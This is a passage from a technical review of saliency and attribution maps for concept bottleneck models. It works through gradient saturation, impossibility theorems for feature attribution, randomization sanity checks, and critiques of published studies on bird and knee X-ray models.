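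The final sigmoid, which turns a logit into a probability, can also cause saturation. Suppose the logit for severe arthritis is 4*c*₁ + 4*c*₂ − 2. With both spurs present, the logit is 6 and the probability is 99.8%. The gradient of the probability is about 0.01 for each spur. Removing one spur lowers the probability to 88%, a drop of 0.12, and removing both lowers it to 12%, a drop of 0.88. The gradient therefore understates the effect of removing one spur by a factor of about 12, and the sum of the two gradients understates the effect of removing both by a factor of more than 40.

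A simple remedy in this case is to compute the map for the logit, which is linear and increases by 4 with each spur. This doesn't work for the ReLU model, because its flat region comes from the hidden unit.

### What training leaves open between 0 and 1

The OR formula and the ReLU model have identical outputs for all hard scores but different gradients, so training on hard annotations gives no basis for choosing between them. This can happen even with a single concept. The functions *c* and 3*c*² − 2*c*³ both give 0 at *c* = 0 and 1 at *c* = 1, so they have the same training loss on any dataset of hard annotations. The flip effect is 1 for both, but at *c* = 1 the gradient of *c* is 1, while the gradient of 3*c*² − 2*c*³, which is 6*c* − 6*c*², is 0.

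The gradient can even have the wrong sign. Adding *a* × *c*(1 − *c*) to a function doesn't change its values at *c* = 0 or *c* = 1, but lowers its gradient at *c* = 1 by *a*, for any number *a*. With *a* = 3, the function *c* becomes 4*c* − 3*c*², whose gradient at *c* = 1 is −2, although switching the concept on still raises the output by 1. By adding one such term per concept, we could give a particular bird any gradient map without changing any output on hard scores. This is impossible if *f* must be linear, because its values at 0 and 1 determine its gradient.

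Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. They assume that the data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space of all possible inputs, as photographs are thought to do in the space of all pixel patterns. A model's outputs on the data determine its gradient along the surface but not in directions that leave it. For any target map, a second model exists that gives the same outputs on the data and has a map close to the target, with a mean squared error of at most *d*/*D*, where *d* is the number of dimensions of the surface and *D* is the number of inputs. They state the result for the plain gradient, gradient times input and the ε-version of LRP. Hard concept scores are isolated points, which have no dimensions, so *d* is zero and the outputs on the data don't constrain the gradient at all.

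With a single concept, IG always gives the flip effect, because completeness fixes the total and that concept receives all of it. With two concepts, how IG divides the total depends on the label predictor's behavior between the hard scores. The functions *c*₁*c*₂ and *c*₁²*c*₂ both compute AND on hard scores, but at (1, 1) IG from (0, 0) gives (½, ½) for *c*₁*c*₂ and (⅔, ⅓) for *c*₁²*c*₂. Sarpong and Commey list implementation invariance among IG's properties, meaning that two networks that compute the same function get the same map. The example is consistent with this property, because two label predictors that give the same outputs on all hard scores can still be different functions.

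Misleading functions exist, but training may not find them. Work on a different problem gives some evidence that gradients at 0/1 inputs are often informative. *Oops I Took A Gradient* (Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues, 2021) draws samples from probability models of binary data, which requires knowing how the log-probability would change if each bit flipped. Instead of trying every flip, it estimates all the changes from one gradient. The estimate is the gradient itself for a bit that is 0 and minus the gradient for a bit that is 1. In one test, on a model of handwritten digits with 784 binary pixels, the samples scored as well on a standard measure of quality as those from a method designed for that specific type of model, while the other general-purpose samplers did worse.

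Grathwohl and colleagues note that many continuous functions can correspond to the same discrete distribution, and their theory favours the one whose gradient changes most slowly. If the slope in one concept changes by at most *L* per unit, the gradient's estimate of the effect of flipping that concept is off by at most *L*/2. A smooth label predictor would therefore have reliable gradients. Their sampler uses the gradient only to propose a flip, then runs the model on the flipped input before deciding whether to accept it, a check that a saliency map lacks. A bad gradient slows the sampler but doesn't make its samples wrong. In trained networks that take the presence or absence of graph links as input, *EvA* (2025) found flips for which the gradient had the wrong sign and pairs of flips whose joint effect was the reverse of their individual effects.

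### A gradient at a score of 0.7

How *f* behaves between 0 and 1 matters most when it was trained on hard annotations but receives soft scores in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a train-test mismatch in independently trained CBMs. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) distinguishes hard CBMs, which round each probability to 0 or 1 before passing it to *f*, from soft CBMs, which pass on the probability even if *f* was trained on hard annotations. Rounding gives *f* the kind of inputs it was trained on, but Park notes that hard CBMs often lose accuracy because they discard the information in the probabilities.

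Suppose a soft CBM gives a bone spur a score of 0.7. The gradient describes how the output changes if the score rises slightly, say to 0.71. The three functions *c*, 3*c*² − 2*c*³ and 4*c* − 3*c*² agree on the hard scores 0 and 1, but their gradients at 0.7 are 1, 1.26 and −0.2. Each gradient is correct for its own function. But the annotations only marked bone spurs as present or absent, so the differences come from how the network interpolates between 0 and 1 rather than from anything it learned about knees.

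It is more useful to read 0.7 as a 70% probability that the spur is present. The natural output is then the average of *f* over random hard scores drawn with the predicted probabilities. *Gradient Estimation for Binary Latent Variables via Gradient Variance Clipping* (2022) gives the exact gradient of this average as an average flip effect, which is the expected output with a score set to 1 minus the expected output with it set to 0. If both spurs have a probability of 0.7, the gradient for the inner spur in the OR model is 0.3, because that spur matters only when the outer one is absent. In the XOR model, the inner spur raises the output by 1 in 30% of cases and lowers it by 1 in 70%, so the gradient is −0.4.

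The gradients of the OR and XOR formulas at (0.7, 0.7) are also 0.3 and −0.4, because the gradient of a multilinear extension equals this average. The gradient of a trained network that receives 0.7 generally differs from it. One can still estimate the average by drawing hard scores, running *f* with the spur on and off for each draw, and averaging the differences. The simplest version draws the concepts independently, which ignores correlations between them.

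In sequential and joint training, unlike independent training, *f* learns from soft scores. If scores near 0.7 are common in the training data, training constrains how *f* behaves there. Some concepts, such as narrowing of the joint space, also come in degrees. An intermediate score can then stand for moderate narrowing, and the gradient can be read as the effect of slightly more narrowing.

### The impossibility theorems

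The failures described so far come from functions chosen to produce them. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that such failures are unavoidable for a broad family of attribution methods.

The theorems apply to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if its map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps, and if doubling a model's output doubles its map. IG has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

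The theorems also require the class of possible models to be rich enough that, roughly, a model's behaviour near the actual scores doesn't determine its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy this condition, but linear models don't because their slope is the same everywhere.

Bilodeau and colleagues then treat reading a map as a hypothesis test. A user might want to decide whether a slightly higher bone spur score would raise or lower the predicted severity. The user may apply any rule to the map, however complicated, including a randomized one. The rule has two success rates, the probability of answering "raises" when that is true and the probability of answering "lowers" when that is true. Each is the worst case over all models in the class for which that answer is correct.

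Someone who ignores the map and answers "raises" with probability *p* is right with probability *p* when that answer is correct and 1 − *p* when it is not, so the two success rates add up to 1. By the theorem, no rule based on a complete and linear map can achieve a sum above 1. In this sense, IG and SHAP can do no better than guessing about local behaviour.

A map that satisfies completeness can fail to show whether a slightly higher concept score would raise or lower the output. Let a model have one concept, with a baseline score of 0 and an actual score of 0.7, and let its output be 0 at the baseline and 0.8 at the actual score. Completeness forces the map to give the concept 0.8, the full change in output. One such model may rise steadily through this point, while another reaches 0.9 at a score of 0.6 and is falling by 0.7. A slightly higher score raises the first model's output and lowers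 the second's, but their maps are identical, so any rule based only on the map gives the same answer for both. The same is true of models that add up a separate function for each concept, because IG and SHAP give each concept the change in its own function between the baseline and the actual score, regardless of the slope at the actual score.

The theorems assume continuous inputs, so as stated they don't cover strictly hard concepts, but the AND and OR models show that the same problem arises there. Suppose we ask whether removing the inner spur alone would change the output. The answer is yes for AND and no for OR, but both models output 1 and have an IG map of (½, ½). A rule that answers "yes" to this map with probability *p* is right about AND with probability *p* and about OR with probability 1 − *p*, and these again sum to 1. Shapley values have the same problem because they are also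 ½ and ½ in both models.

Bilodeau and colleagues extend their results to the practical tasks of finding features that a model should not be using and telling people what they could change to get a different decision. They also describe a setting in which the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. To test whether such failures occur in ordinary trained networks, they ran experiments on eight datasets. They report ROC curves, which plot the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, and the curves for IG and SHAP were often close to it.

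The theorems do not cover the plain gradient because it is not complete. By definition, the gradient is right for infinitesimal changes, but it has no such guarantee for a flip. The result is also a worst case over models, so it does not imply that IG fails on a particular label predictor. A small network trained on ten concepts may well be close to linear, like the film review classifier that Ancona and colleagues tested, and in that case gradients, IG and flips would nearly agree. However, the user cannot tell from the map whether *f* is close to linear, and has to run *f* on changed scores to find out.

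Comparing several maps is not a good substitute for this check. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so IG and SHAP may agree because of their shared assumptions. A linear *f* does not remove every obstacle either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which includes proofs checked by computer in Lean, shows that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be at once faithful, stable across models and complete. It proposes a partial order, which leaves some features unranked relative to each other. This would suit the black crown and black throat, whose order of importance can change from one training run to the next.

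### Running the label predictor instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model, then evaluating the model repeatedly to find the answer. For continuous inputs, this can take many evaluations, about 20,000 in one example from their paper.

A concept layer makes it much easier to compute the effect of flipping each concept. For *k* hard concepts, we run *f* once on the actual scores and once more for each concept with only that concept switched, which is *k* + 1 runs in total. The concept predictor *g*, which usually takes the most compute, runs only once because the flips happen after it.

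| What the user wants to know | Runs of *f* for *k* concepts | 10 concepts | 112 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every single flip | *k* + 1 | 11 | 113 |
| Every single flip and every pair | 1 + *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)/2 | 56 | 6,329 |
| Every combination | 2ᵏ | 1,024 | about 5 × 10³³ |

For a bird model, 113 rows of 112 numbers fit easily into a single batch. A gradient still takes less compute, since one backward pass covers all the concepts. This matters to Grathwohl and colleagues because their sampler needs new estimates at every step, but the difference is negligible when explaining one prediction. The ten concepts in the knee model are graded, so flipping one also requires choosing low and high values.

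Single flips can also miss concepts that matter. In the OR model, flipping either concept alone has no effect, and only flipping both reveals that the spurs matter. Testing all pairs would catch this case, but if any one of three concepts were enough for the prediction, the user would have to remove all three. Testing every combination is possible with ten concepts but not with 112, although many combinations describe impossible birds anyway.

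When there are too many combinations, the user can sample them. Using Owen's formula, the user can estimate Shapley values by drawing a random *t* between 0 and 1, switching on each of the other concepts with probability *t*, measuring the flip effect of the concept of interest, and averaging the results over many draws. This procedure evaluates *f* only at hard scores, so it avoids the arbitrary region between 0 and 1. For both *c*₁*c*₂ and *c*₁²*c*₂ it would converge to ½ for each concept, whereas IG gave different answers for the two functions. Averaging removes the difference between AND and OR, so it is worth also keeping the individual flip effects, which do distinguish them.

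Ordinary image classifiers have no concept scores to flip, which is one reason to look for a gradient that works without them. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, start with a classifier and a separate network that predicts concepts from the same input or hidden layer. Each network has a gradient with respect to that input. Their method combines the two gradients by the chain rule to estimate how the class score changes as the concept changes. For one concept, the formula is

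(∇concept · ∇class) / ‖∇concept‖²,

where the dot product measures how far the two gradients point in the same direction. The aim is to improve on concept activation vectors (CAVs), an older method that represents each concept as a single straight direction in a hidden layer. In a synthetic test, the concepts were sine functions of the inputs and the correct gradients were known. Concept Gradient had a mean squared error of 0.0036, compared with 0.035 for the best CAV.

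This method handles nonlinearity between the input and the concept. It still produces a local gradient with respect to the concept, so it has the same difficulty with flips. In a CBM, where the class score is a function of the concepts, the formula for all concepts jointly reduces to the plain gradient of *f* if small changes to the input can move each concept separately.

Bai and colleagues also tested ordinary bird classifiers on CUB with the usual 112 concepts. For each photograph, they measured what share of the concepts labelled as present appeared among the 30 that the map ranked highest. On one network, Concept Gradient scored 98% when it treated each concept separately, and the CAV method scored 73%. The joint version scored 31%, close to the 27% that a random ranking would average. Bai and colleagues take this low score as evidence that the joint version does not match human perception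 of importance. But the test measures whether the top-ranked concepts are visible in the photograph, not whether they affect the prediction, which may depend on a concept that is absent.

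## Randomization tests and what passing them proves

A direct way to check a map is to change the concept scores and rerun the label predictor. A popular alternative is to change the model. Researchers replace a network's trained weights with random numbers, which destroys what the network learned, and see whether the map changes too. Almost all the evidence from these tests is about pixel maps, but a few short calculations show what we can learn from them about concept maps.

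### The original tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests. One, the model parameter randomization test, computes a map for a trained network, randomizes the network's weights and computes the map again for the same image. The cascading version starts at the output layer and works down until no trained weights remain. Another version randomizes one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others.

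The data randomization test compares saliency maps from two networks, one trained on the true labels and the other on shuffled labels. The second network is trained until it predicts the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. Because the shuffled labels have no relation to the images, this network can only memorise them, and its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. A useful map should look different for the two networks.

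Adebayo and colleagues ran the first test on Inception v3, a large classifier of everyday photographs. They ran both tests on a small convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron, using handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. They compared maps by computing the rank correlation of the pixel values, once with their signs and once without. For the photographs, they also used SSIM, which compares the maps patch by patch, and HOG similarity, which compares the directions of their edges.

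The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients. Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, failed. Its maps hardly changed however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomized. For a network that estimates a child's age from a skeletal X-ray, the maps from trained and completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM, also failed. The failing maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without using any trained model.

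The results for IG and gradient times input depended on the measure. In one photograph, the outline of a bird remained visible in the maps after several blocks of Inception had random weights. The absolute rank correlation also captured this similarity, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues attributed the difference to the multiplication by the input. A photograph multiplied by either of two unrelated sets of random numbers still looks like the photograph.

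### Disputes over the tests

Some of these results may reflect the images more than the methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture. A random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network should respond to it too. The two networks' maps can then look alike even if the saliency method depends on the model. The choice of task is a confounder because it affects both the trained model and the test images.

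They therefore designed tasks that a trained network should solve using other parts of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of about half the digits and trained a network to recognise which digits were incomplete. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. A random network's map highlighted both photographs, while the trained network's map highlighted the espresso. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed these tests. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a map should depend on the model, but suspect this requirement is too weak to tell good methods from bad ones.

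Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that a randomization test can give the worse method a better score. They took the 30 image regions ranked highest in each map, replaced them one after another with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on this blurring test than the plain gradient, gradient times input and IG, although Guided Backpropagation had done worse than all three on the randomization test.

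The similarity measures used in randomization tests give noisy maps better scores. SSIM depends on the covariance between two maps, and a map of pure noise has zero covariance with any other map, so it gets an excellent score while containing no information about the model. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage in these tests.

The other reason is that randomizing from the top leaves part of the model intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, whether their weights are trained or random, so a good map should leave the lake blank either way. Large activations also tend to remain influential after the weights above them are randomized. Binder and colleagues proved that if one group of activations is at least ten times as large as another group with the same number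 of activations, random weights have only about a 3% chance of making the smaller activations contribute more. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, randomizing that layer may barely change the output, and a map that changed completely would then be wrong.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects a map at all, but should not be used to rank methods that pass. They also stress that signs matter, citing a 2018 note in which Sundararajan and Taly showed that IG passes the cascading test when one compares signed maps.

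To repair the test, Hedström and colleagues proposed two versions in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023) and developed them further in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Smooth MPRT uses repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise. Efficient MPRT replaces the similarity measure with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes after full randomization.

In 2026, the result of a randomization test still depended on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier with a built-in map. The cosine similarity between the maps before and after randomization was 0.963, which suggests that almost nothing had changed, but the overlap between their top 10% of image patches was 0.109, about what chance would give. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that, for a variant of LRP, randomizing the last three layers of a network left the rank correlation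 at about 1.00, while SSIM fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues, but keeps the rank correlation of absolute values, which ignores the signs.

Researchers also still use methods that failed the tests. *CBM-Bench* (2026), for example, uses Guided Grad-CAM, among other methods, to measure whether the concept predictors of CBMs rely on the right part of an image. Its ranking of six models on CUB by Guided Grad-CAM had a correlation of −0.03 with its ranking by gradient times input. The choice of method therefore largely determined which model seemed to locate its concepts best.

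### Randomizing the label predictor

No published study appears to have run these tests on maps of the concept-to-label step. The results below are derived from the formulas, not from experiments.

The simplest randomization test keeps the concept scores fixed and randomizes the weights of *f*. For the goldfinch photograph with hard scores (1, 0, 1), one random draw might give the following.

| Concept | Score | Trained weight | Random weight | Gradient times input, trained | Gradient times input, random |
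|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow belly | 1 | 2 | −0.7 | 2 | −0.7 |
| Red wing | 0 | −1.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Black wing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The red wing gets zero both times because its score is zero, and any other weight would give the same result. This also holds for a multilayer *f* and for IG with an all-zero baseline.

With more concepts, these shared zeros can dominate the comparison. Suppose 30 of the 112 bird concepts are present and the trained and random weights are unrelated. The absolute maps would still have a rank correlation of about 0.97, because the same 82 absent concepts tie for last place in both. The signed maps would have an average correlation of zero if positive and negative random weights are equally likely. Adebayo and colleagues found the same split between absolute and signed maps for images, with the bird's outline in place of the list of present concepts.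 The split also depends on the coding, since storing absent concepts as −1 would remove the zeros.

The problem is milder with logits because few of them are exactly zero. But with equal weights, a concept with a logit of −4 still gets a bar eight times as long as one with a logit of 0.5, so concepts with extreme scores tend to keep their long bars under random weights, much as large activations do in the theorem of Binder and colleagues. It is safer to compare signed values, leave out concepts with a score of zero and repeat the random draw many times.

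Whether the shared zeros count as a failure depends on which changes the map is supposed to predict. Setting the red wing's score to zero changes nothing under either set of weights, so zero is correct for both. But adding a red wing lowers the logit by 1.5 with the trained weights and raises it by 1.2 with the random ones. With a tolerance of 1, no single number is close enough to both effects.

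The same reasoning applies to any method. If a method gives two models the same map, but the effect of some change differs between them by more than twice the tolerance, the map must be wrong for at least one of them, so the method can't serve as a general guide to that change. Gradient times input with 0/1 coding is therefore unsuitable for predicting the effect of adding an absent concept, even though it exactly predicts the effect of removing a present one when *f* is linear.

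Passing the test does not prove that a map is faithful. The plain gradient of a linear *f* is the list of weights, so new weights produce a new map. If a programming error shifted every bar by one place, the yellow belly would get the red wing's weight, the red wing would get the black wing's, and the black wing would get the yellow belly's. The map for the trained model would be (−1.5, 0.5, 2), while the actual flip effects are (2, −1.5, 0.5). All three values would be wrong, yet randomizing the weights would change this map as much as it would change the correct one.

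A method can also pass because its designers built it to. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) compute gradient times input for every class. At each pixel, a class's map keeps a positive value only if no other class has a higher one, and a negative value only if no other class has a lower one. In a random network, a given class rarely has the highest or lowest value at a pixel, so its map goes almost blank. They confirmed that randomizing any layer of VGG-19 had this effect. The trained network's maps remained comparable in quality to ordinary gradient times input.

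On a bird model with 200 species and random weights, the goldfinch would win only about one concept in a hundred, so this method would easily pass the randomization test. But suppose the trained weight of "yellow belly" is 2 for the goldfinch and 2.1 for the warbler. The warbler wins the concept, and the goldfinch's map assigns zero to "yellow belly", although removing it would lower the goldfinch logit by 2. The competition may help find concepts that favour one species over all the others, but the resulting map predicts the effect of removing a concept on the logit less accurately than the map it replaced.

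*GeoXplain* (2026), which applies attribution methods to a weather model, describes passing the randomization test as necessary for trustworthy attribution but not enough to establish scientific validity.

### Shuffling the labels or the concepts

Data randomization is harder to apply to the bird data. All CUB training photographs of a species share one row of concepts, so if we shuffle the labels across photographs, identical rows get many different labels and no independent *f* can memorise them. Its training accuracy would be far below the 95% that Adebayo and colleagues required. With a penalty on large weights, a linear *f* would have weights close to zero, and its map would be nearly blank whichever formula we used. The test would then compare a model that learned something with one that learned almost nothing, and even the shifted map from the programming error would pass.

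We could shuffle the labels across species instead, so that every goldfinch gets the label "crow" and every crow gets some other species' name. *f* can learn this task perfectly, but it is the original task with the species renamed. For a goldfinch photograph, the model now predicts "crow" using the weights it previously used for "goldfinch", apart from differences between training runs. The map of the predicted species should therefore stay the same, which is not evidence against the method. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) makes a similar objection to randomization tests in general. Networks can extract accurate knowledge even from corrupted labels, so an unchanged map may reflect something the two models share.

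The original form of the test works better with soft scores, because each photograph then usually has its own row of numbers, and a large enough multilayer *f* can memorise shuffled labels as an image network does.

A third test reorders the concept columns and retrains a linear *f*. The new *f* should learn the same weights in the new order, and all five kinds of map should be reordered the same way. If a map stayed in the old order, that would reveal a bug in how the software attaches names to bars. Neither this test nor any map of *f* can show whether the original names were right.

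Testing the concepts themselves requires breaking the link between the images and their concept labels. Park did this by randomly reassigning whole rows of labels across training images and retraining each model. The labels kept their frequencies and their correlations with one another but no longer carried information about the images or classes. If a model predicts from its named concepts alone, its accuracy should then fall to chance.

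On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, Park's model and a hard CBM stayed at or near chance accuracy. A stochastic CBM, which models the uncertainty in its concepts, reached 5% on CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%. The label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues was almost as accurate as with the true concept labels. Park measured accuracy, not saliency maps, but the result matters for maps too. The retrained label-free model's bars would have concept names beside them, although its concept labels were unrelated to the images.

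### Models with random concepts

Researchers have also used randomization as a control on the concepts, in two ways. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) randomized an image classifier and then ran CRAFT, a method that extracts concepts from a network's activations. For the class "chain saw", the extracted concepts depended mainly on colour and differed drastically from those of the trained network. This shows that CRAFT's concepts depend on what the network learned, but it doesn't show that people would name them correctly.

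Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead kept the trained network and randomized the concepts. A post-hoc CBM turns an existing network's activations into concept scores, usually with one weighted sum per concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues drew the weights of these sums at random, froze them and trained only a linear *f* on the resulting scores, which had no meaning that a person could name.

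Accuracy rose with the number of random concepts and approached that of the network without a bottleneck. This happened on CUB, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes. Post-hoc CBMs with meaningful concept lists did only marginally better than those with the same number of random concepts.

This works because enough random sums preserve the information in the activations. Suppose the network has two activations, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and the random concepts are

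*c*₁ = 0.6*a*₁ + 0.8*a*₂ and *c*₂ = 0.8*a*₁ − 0.6*a*₂.

Solving for the first activation gives *a*₁ = 0.6*c*₁ + 0.8*c*₂. If the original network's logit was 5*a*₁, a label predictor with weights 3 and 4 reproduces it exactly. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove more generally that *m* random concepts are enough when the activations lie in an *m*-dimensional linear subspace. *m* can be much smaller than the number of activations, because activations tend to vary in few independent directions.

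The gradient map in the example, (3, 4), would pass the randomization test and correctly predict every change in the logit even if someone labelled the two scores "yellow belly" and "red wing".

The control is more informative when *f* can use only a few concepts. *VLG-CBM* (2024) measures the average number of concepts with nonzero weights per class. When this number was large, a random concept layer came close to the best possible accuracy. As the number fell, the random layer's accuracy dropped quickly, while the paper's own model lost little. Good accuracy is therefore better evidence that the concepts carry useful information when each class uses a handful of them rather than hundreds, though it does not show that the concepts are named correctly.

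Schmalwasser and colleagues also tested the concept names more directly on Elements, where the true concepts of every image are known. They replaced the learned *f* with the correct rule for deriving the class from the true concepts, which works only if each score measures the concept it is named after. Some of the models learned their concepts from true labels, and others from labels generated by the vision-language models CLIP and Grounding DINO.

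| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy on the task | Class accuracy with the learned *f* | Class accuracy with the correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

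The learned *f* classified almost every image correctly in all five cases. With the correct rule, the Grounding DINO model was barely better than chance, which is about 3% for the 36 classes. Grounding DINO had trouble recognising when a concept was present, but its concept accuracy was still 85% because most concepts are absent from any one image. Random errors did little harm because they largely averaged out during training. The vision-language models' errors were systematic, so training built them into the concept scores, and the learned *f* compensated for them. A gradient map of that *f* could correctly show which scores it used but misrepresent which shapes, colours and textures mattered.

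## Saliency maps computed on trained concept bottleneck models

Two studies computed gradient-based maps for the concept-to-label step of models trained on bird images. Both found maps that looked wrong and used them to draw conclusions about what the models had learned. When this step, *f*, is linear, the maps are its weights multiplied by the concept scores, so we can check how much of each result comes from the model and how much from the formula.

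### Maps compared with those of an oracle

Margeloiu and colleagues assumed that a CBM should rely on each concept as much as what they call the concept oracle does. The oracle is the *f* of the independent CBM, given the true concept annotations instead of *g*'s predictions. They computed IG maps on CUB for the oracle, a sequential CBM and a joint CBM, and used *R*² to measure how well the maps agreed. *R*² is 1 when one map is a perfect linear function of the other.

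| Maps compared | *R*² |
|---|---|
| Oracle and sequential CBM | 0.47 ± 0.04 |
| Oracle and joint CBM | 0.24 ± 0.07 |
| Sequential CBM and joint CBM | 0.07 ± 0.04 |

They concluded that the models use concepts as proxies for information about the label and that the importance of individual concepts in these models "does not correspond to their true importance".

The low values don't establish this, because the maps differ in two ways. With a linear *f* and a baseline of zero, the default in the software library they used, the oracle's map is the independent model's weights times the annotations. The sequential model's map multiplies different weights by different scores, and a change in either the weights or the scores lowers *R*².

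The scores probably differ in coding as well as accuracy. In Koh and colleagues' design, which Margeloiu and colleagues' experiments mostly follow, the sequential and joint label predictors receive logits. In the oracle's map, every absent concept is exactly zero, while in a map based on logits the same concept can have a long bar. This alone can lower *R*² a lot. The goldfinch model with 0/1 coding and its copy with −1/+1 coding produce the same logit for every bird, but the *R*² between their maps of the example photograph is only 0.33.

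The weights can also differ for good reasons. Koh and colleagues point out that a sequential *f* can adapt to how well *g* predicts each concept. If *g* often gets the leg colour wrong, a good *f* should rely on it less than the oracle does, because the oracle always receives the correct colour. Each model can also divide weight differently between correlated concepts, such as the black crown and black throat. A low *R*² may therefore reflect a real difference in how the two predictors weigh their inputs. For a linear *f*, IG maps give each concept's exact contribution relative to the baseline. Margeloiu and colleagues use "true importance" to mean the concepts' importance to one other predictor.

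As the paper notes, a sequential *g* trains only on the concepts, so its training doesn't reward learning about the label. Its map still reached an *R*² of only 0.47 with the oracle's, so much of the disagreement can arise without that reward. The joint model's lower *R*² of 0.24 might reflect label information in the scores, but testing this would take two controls. One is the independent CBM, which has the same weights as the oracle, so any difference between their maps would come from the scores. The other is a second training run of the same model, which would show how much *R*² varies with the random seed alone.

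It also matters which species' logit the maps explain, and the paper doesn't specify this. If each map explained its own model's prediction, a CBM's mistake could lead to a comparison between maps for two different species.

### X-ray models with a single concept

An experiment that doesn't need a saliency map gives better evidence that a joint model's scores carry extra information. Margeloiu and colleagues trained knee X-ray models with only one concept in the bottleneck, for each of the ten concepts. They compared these models' errors with those of an oracle given that concept's true value. The errors below are root mean square errors in the predicted severity grade, averaged over five training runs.

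| Model | Range over the ten one-concept models | Average | With all ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

A joint model with a single concept did almost as well as one with all ten, and the choice of concept hardly mattered. The oracle's error is roughly the lowest achievable from a concept's true value alone. For the tenth concept, one of the two least useful to the oracle, that error was 0.80, but the joint model that used this concept had the lowest error of all, 0.44. Its concept score must therefore have contained other information about the severity of the arthritis.

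A saliency map of this model would have a single bar, which would be accurate for *f* because *f* has no other input. But a user would be wrong to conclude that the tenth concept determined the grade, because the score represents much more than that concept.

The sequential models also beat the oracle on nine of the ten concepts, though by much smaller margins, and tied on the other. Margeloiu and colleagues describe these errors as similar. The small advantage is probably because *g* outputs a continuous number, while the radiologists chose one of a few grades. A score halfway between two grades can reflect how advanced the disease looks, even though *g* never trained on the severity grade.

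The experiment constrains the joint model unusually tightly, since any information about severity has to pass through one number. With all ten concepts, the joint and sequential models had the same error, so the joint model had no visible advantage. The authors note that results depend on *λ*, which sets the penalty for departing from the annotations. They set it to 1, as Koh and colleagues had. They don't report how accurately the one-concept models predicted their concept, so we can't tell how far the joint model's scores had moved from it.

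The paper contradicts itself about how the models respond to interventions, which correct their predicted concepts. According to the text, the joint and sequential models respond worse than the independent one, which the paper treats as a sign that they don't use concepts as intended. The caption of the accompanying figure, which reproduces Koh and colleagues' intervention results, has them responding better. Koh and colleagues' summary supports the text, because they report a trade-off between accuracy with and without interventions, and the independent model did worst without them on X-rays. The table above also covers a complete intervention, since replacing all ten scores in the independent model with their true values turns it into the oracle. This lowers its error from 0.44 to 0.16.

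### The reversed maps of a Baltimore oriole

In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) wanted to show users which concepts contributed most to a prediction, so that users would know which to check and correct. They trained four CBMs on CUB, each with a single linear layer as *f*, and applied LRP to the concept-to-label step. The models identified 75% to 79% of test birds correctly.

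All four models recognised a photograph of a Baltimore oriole, but their maps differed. The independent model and one joint model gave positive relevance only to concepts that *g* had predicted as present. The sequential model and the other joint model mostly gave positive relevance to absent concepts and negative relevance to present ones. Furby and colleagues suggest that these two models had learned to prioritise the absence of concepts. This reversed pattern was common but didn't occur for every photograph, and they left its cause as an open question.

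The two groups differ in what *f* receives. The independent model and the first joint model have a sigmoid between *g* and *f*, so *f* receives probabilities. The other two models have no sigmoid, so *f* receives logits. In the first group, an absent concept has a probability close to zero, so it gets almost no relevance whatever its weight, like the red wing in the goldfinch example. This group's maps therefore don't show that *f* uses only the concepts that are present.

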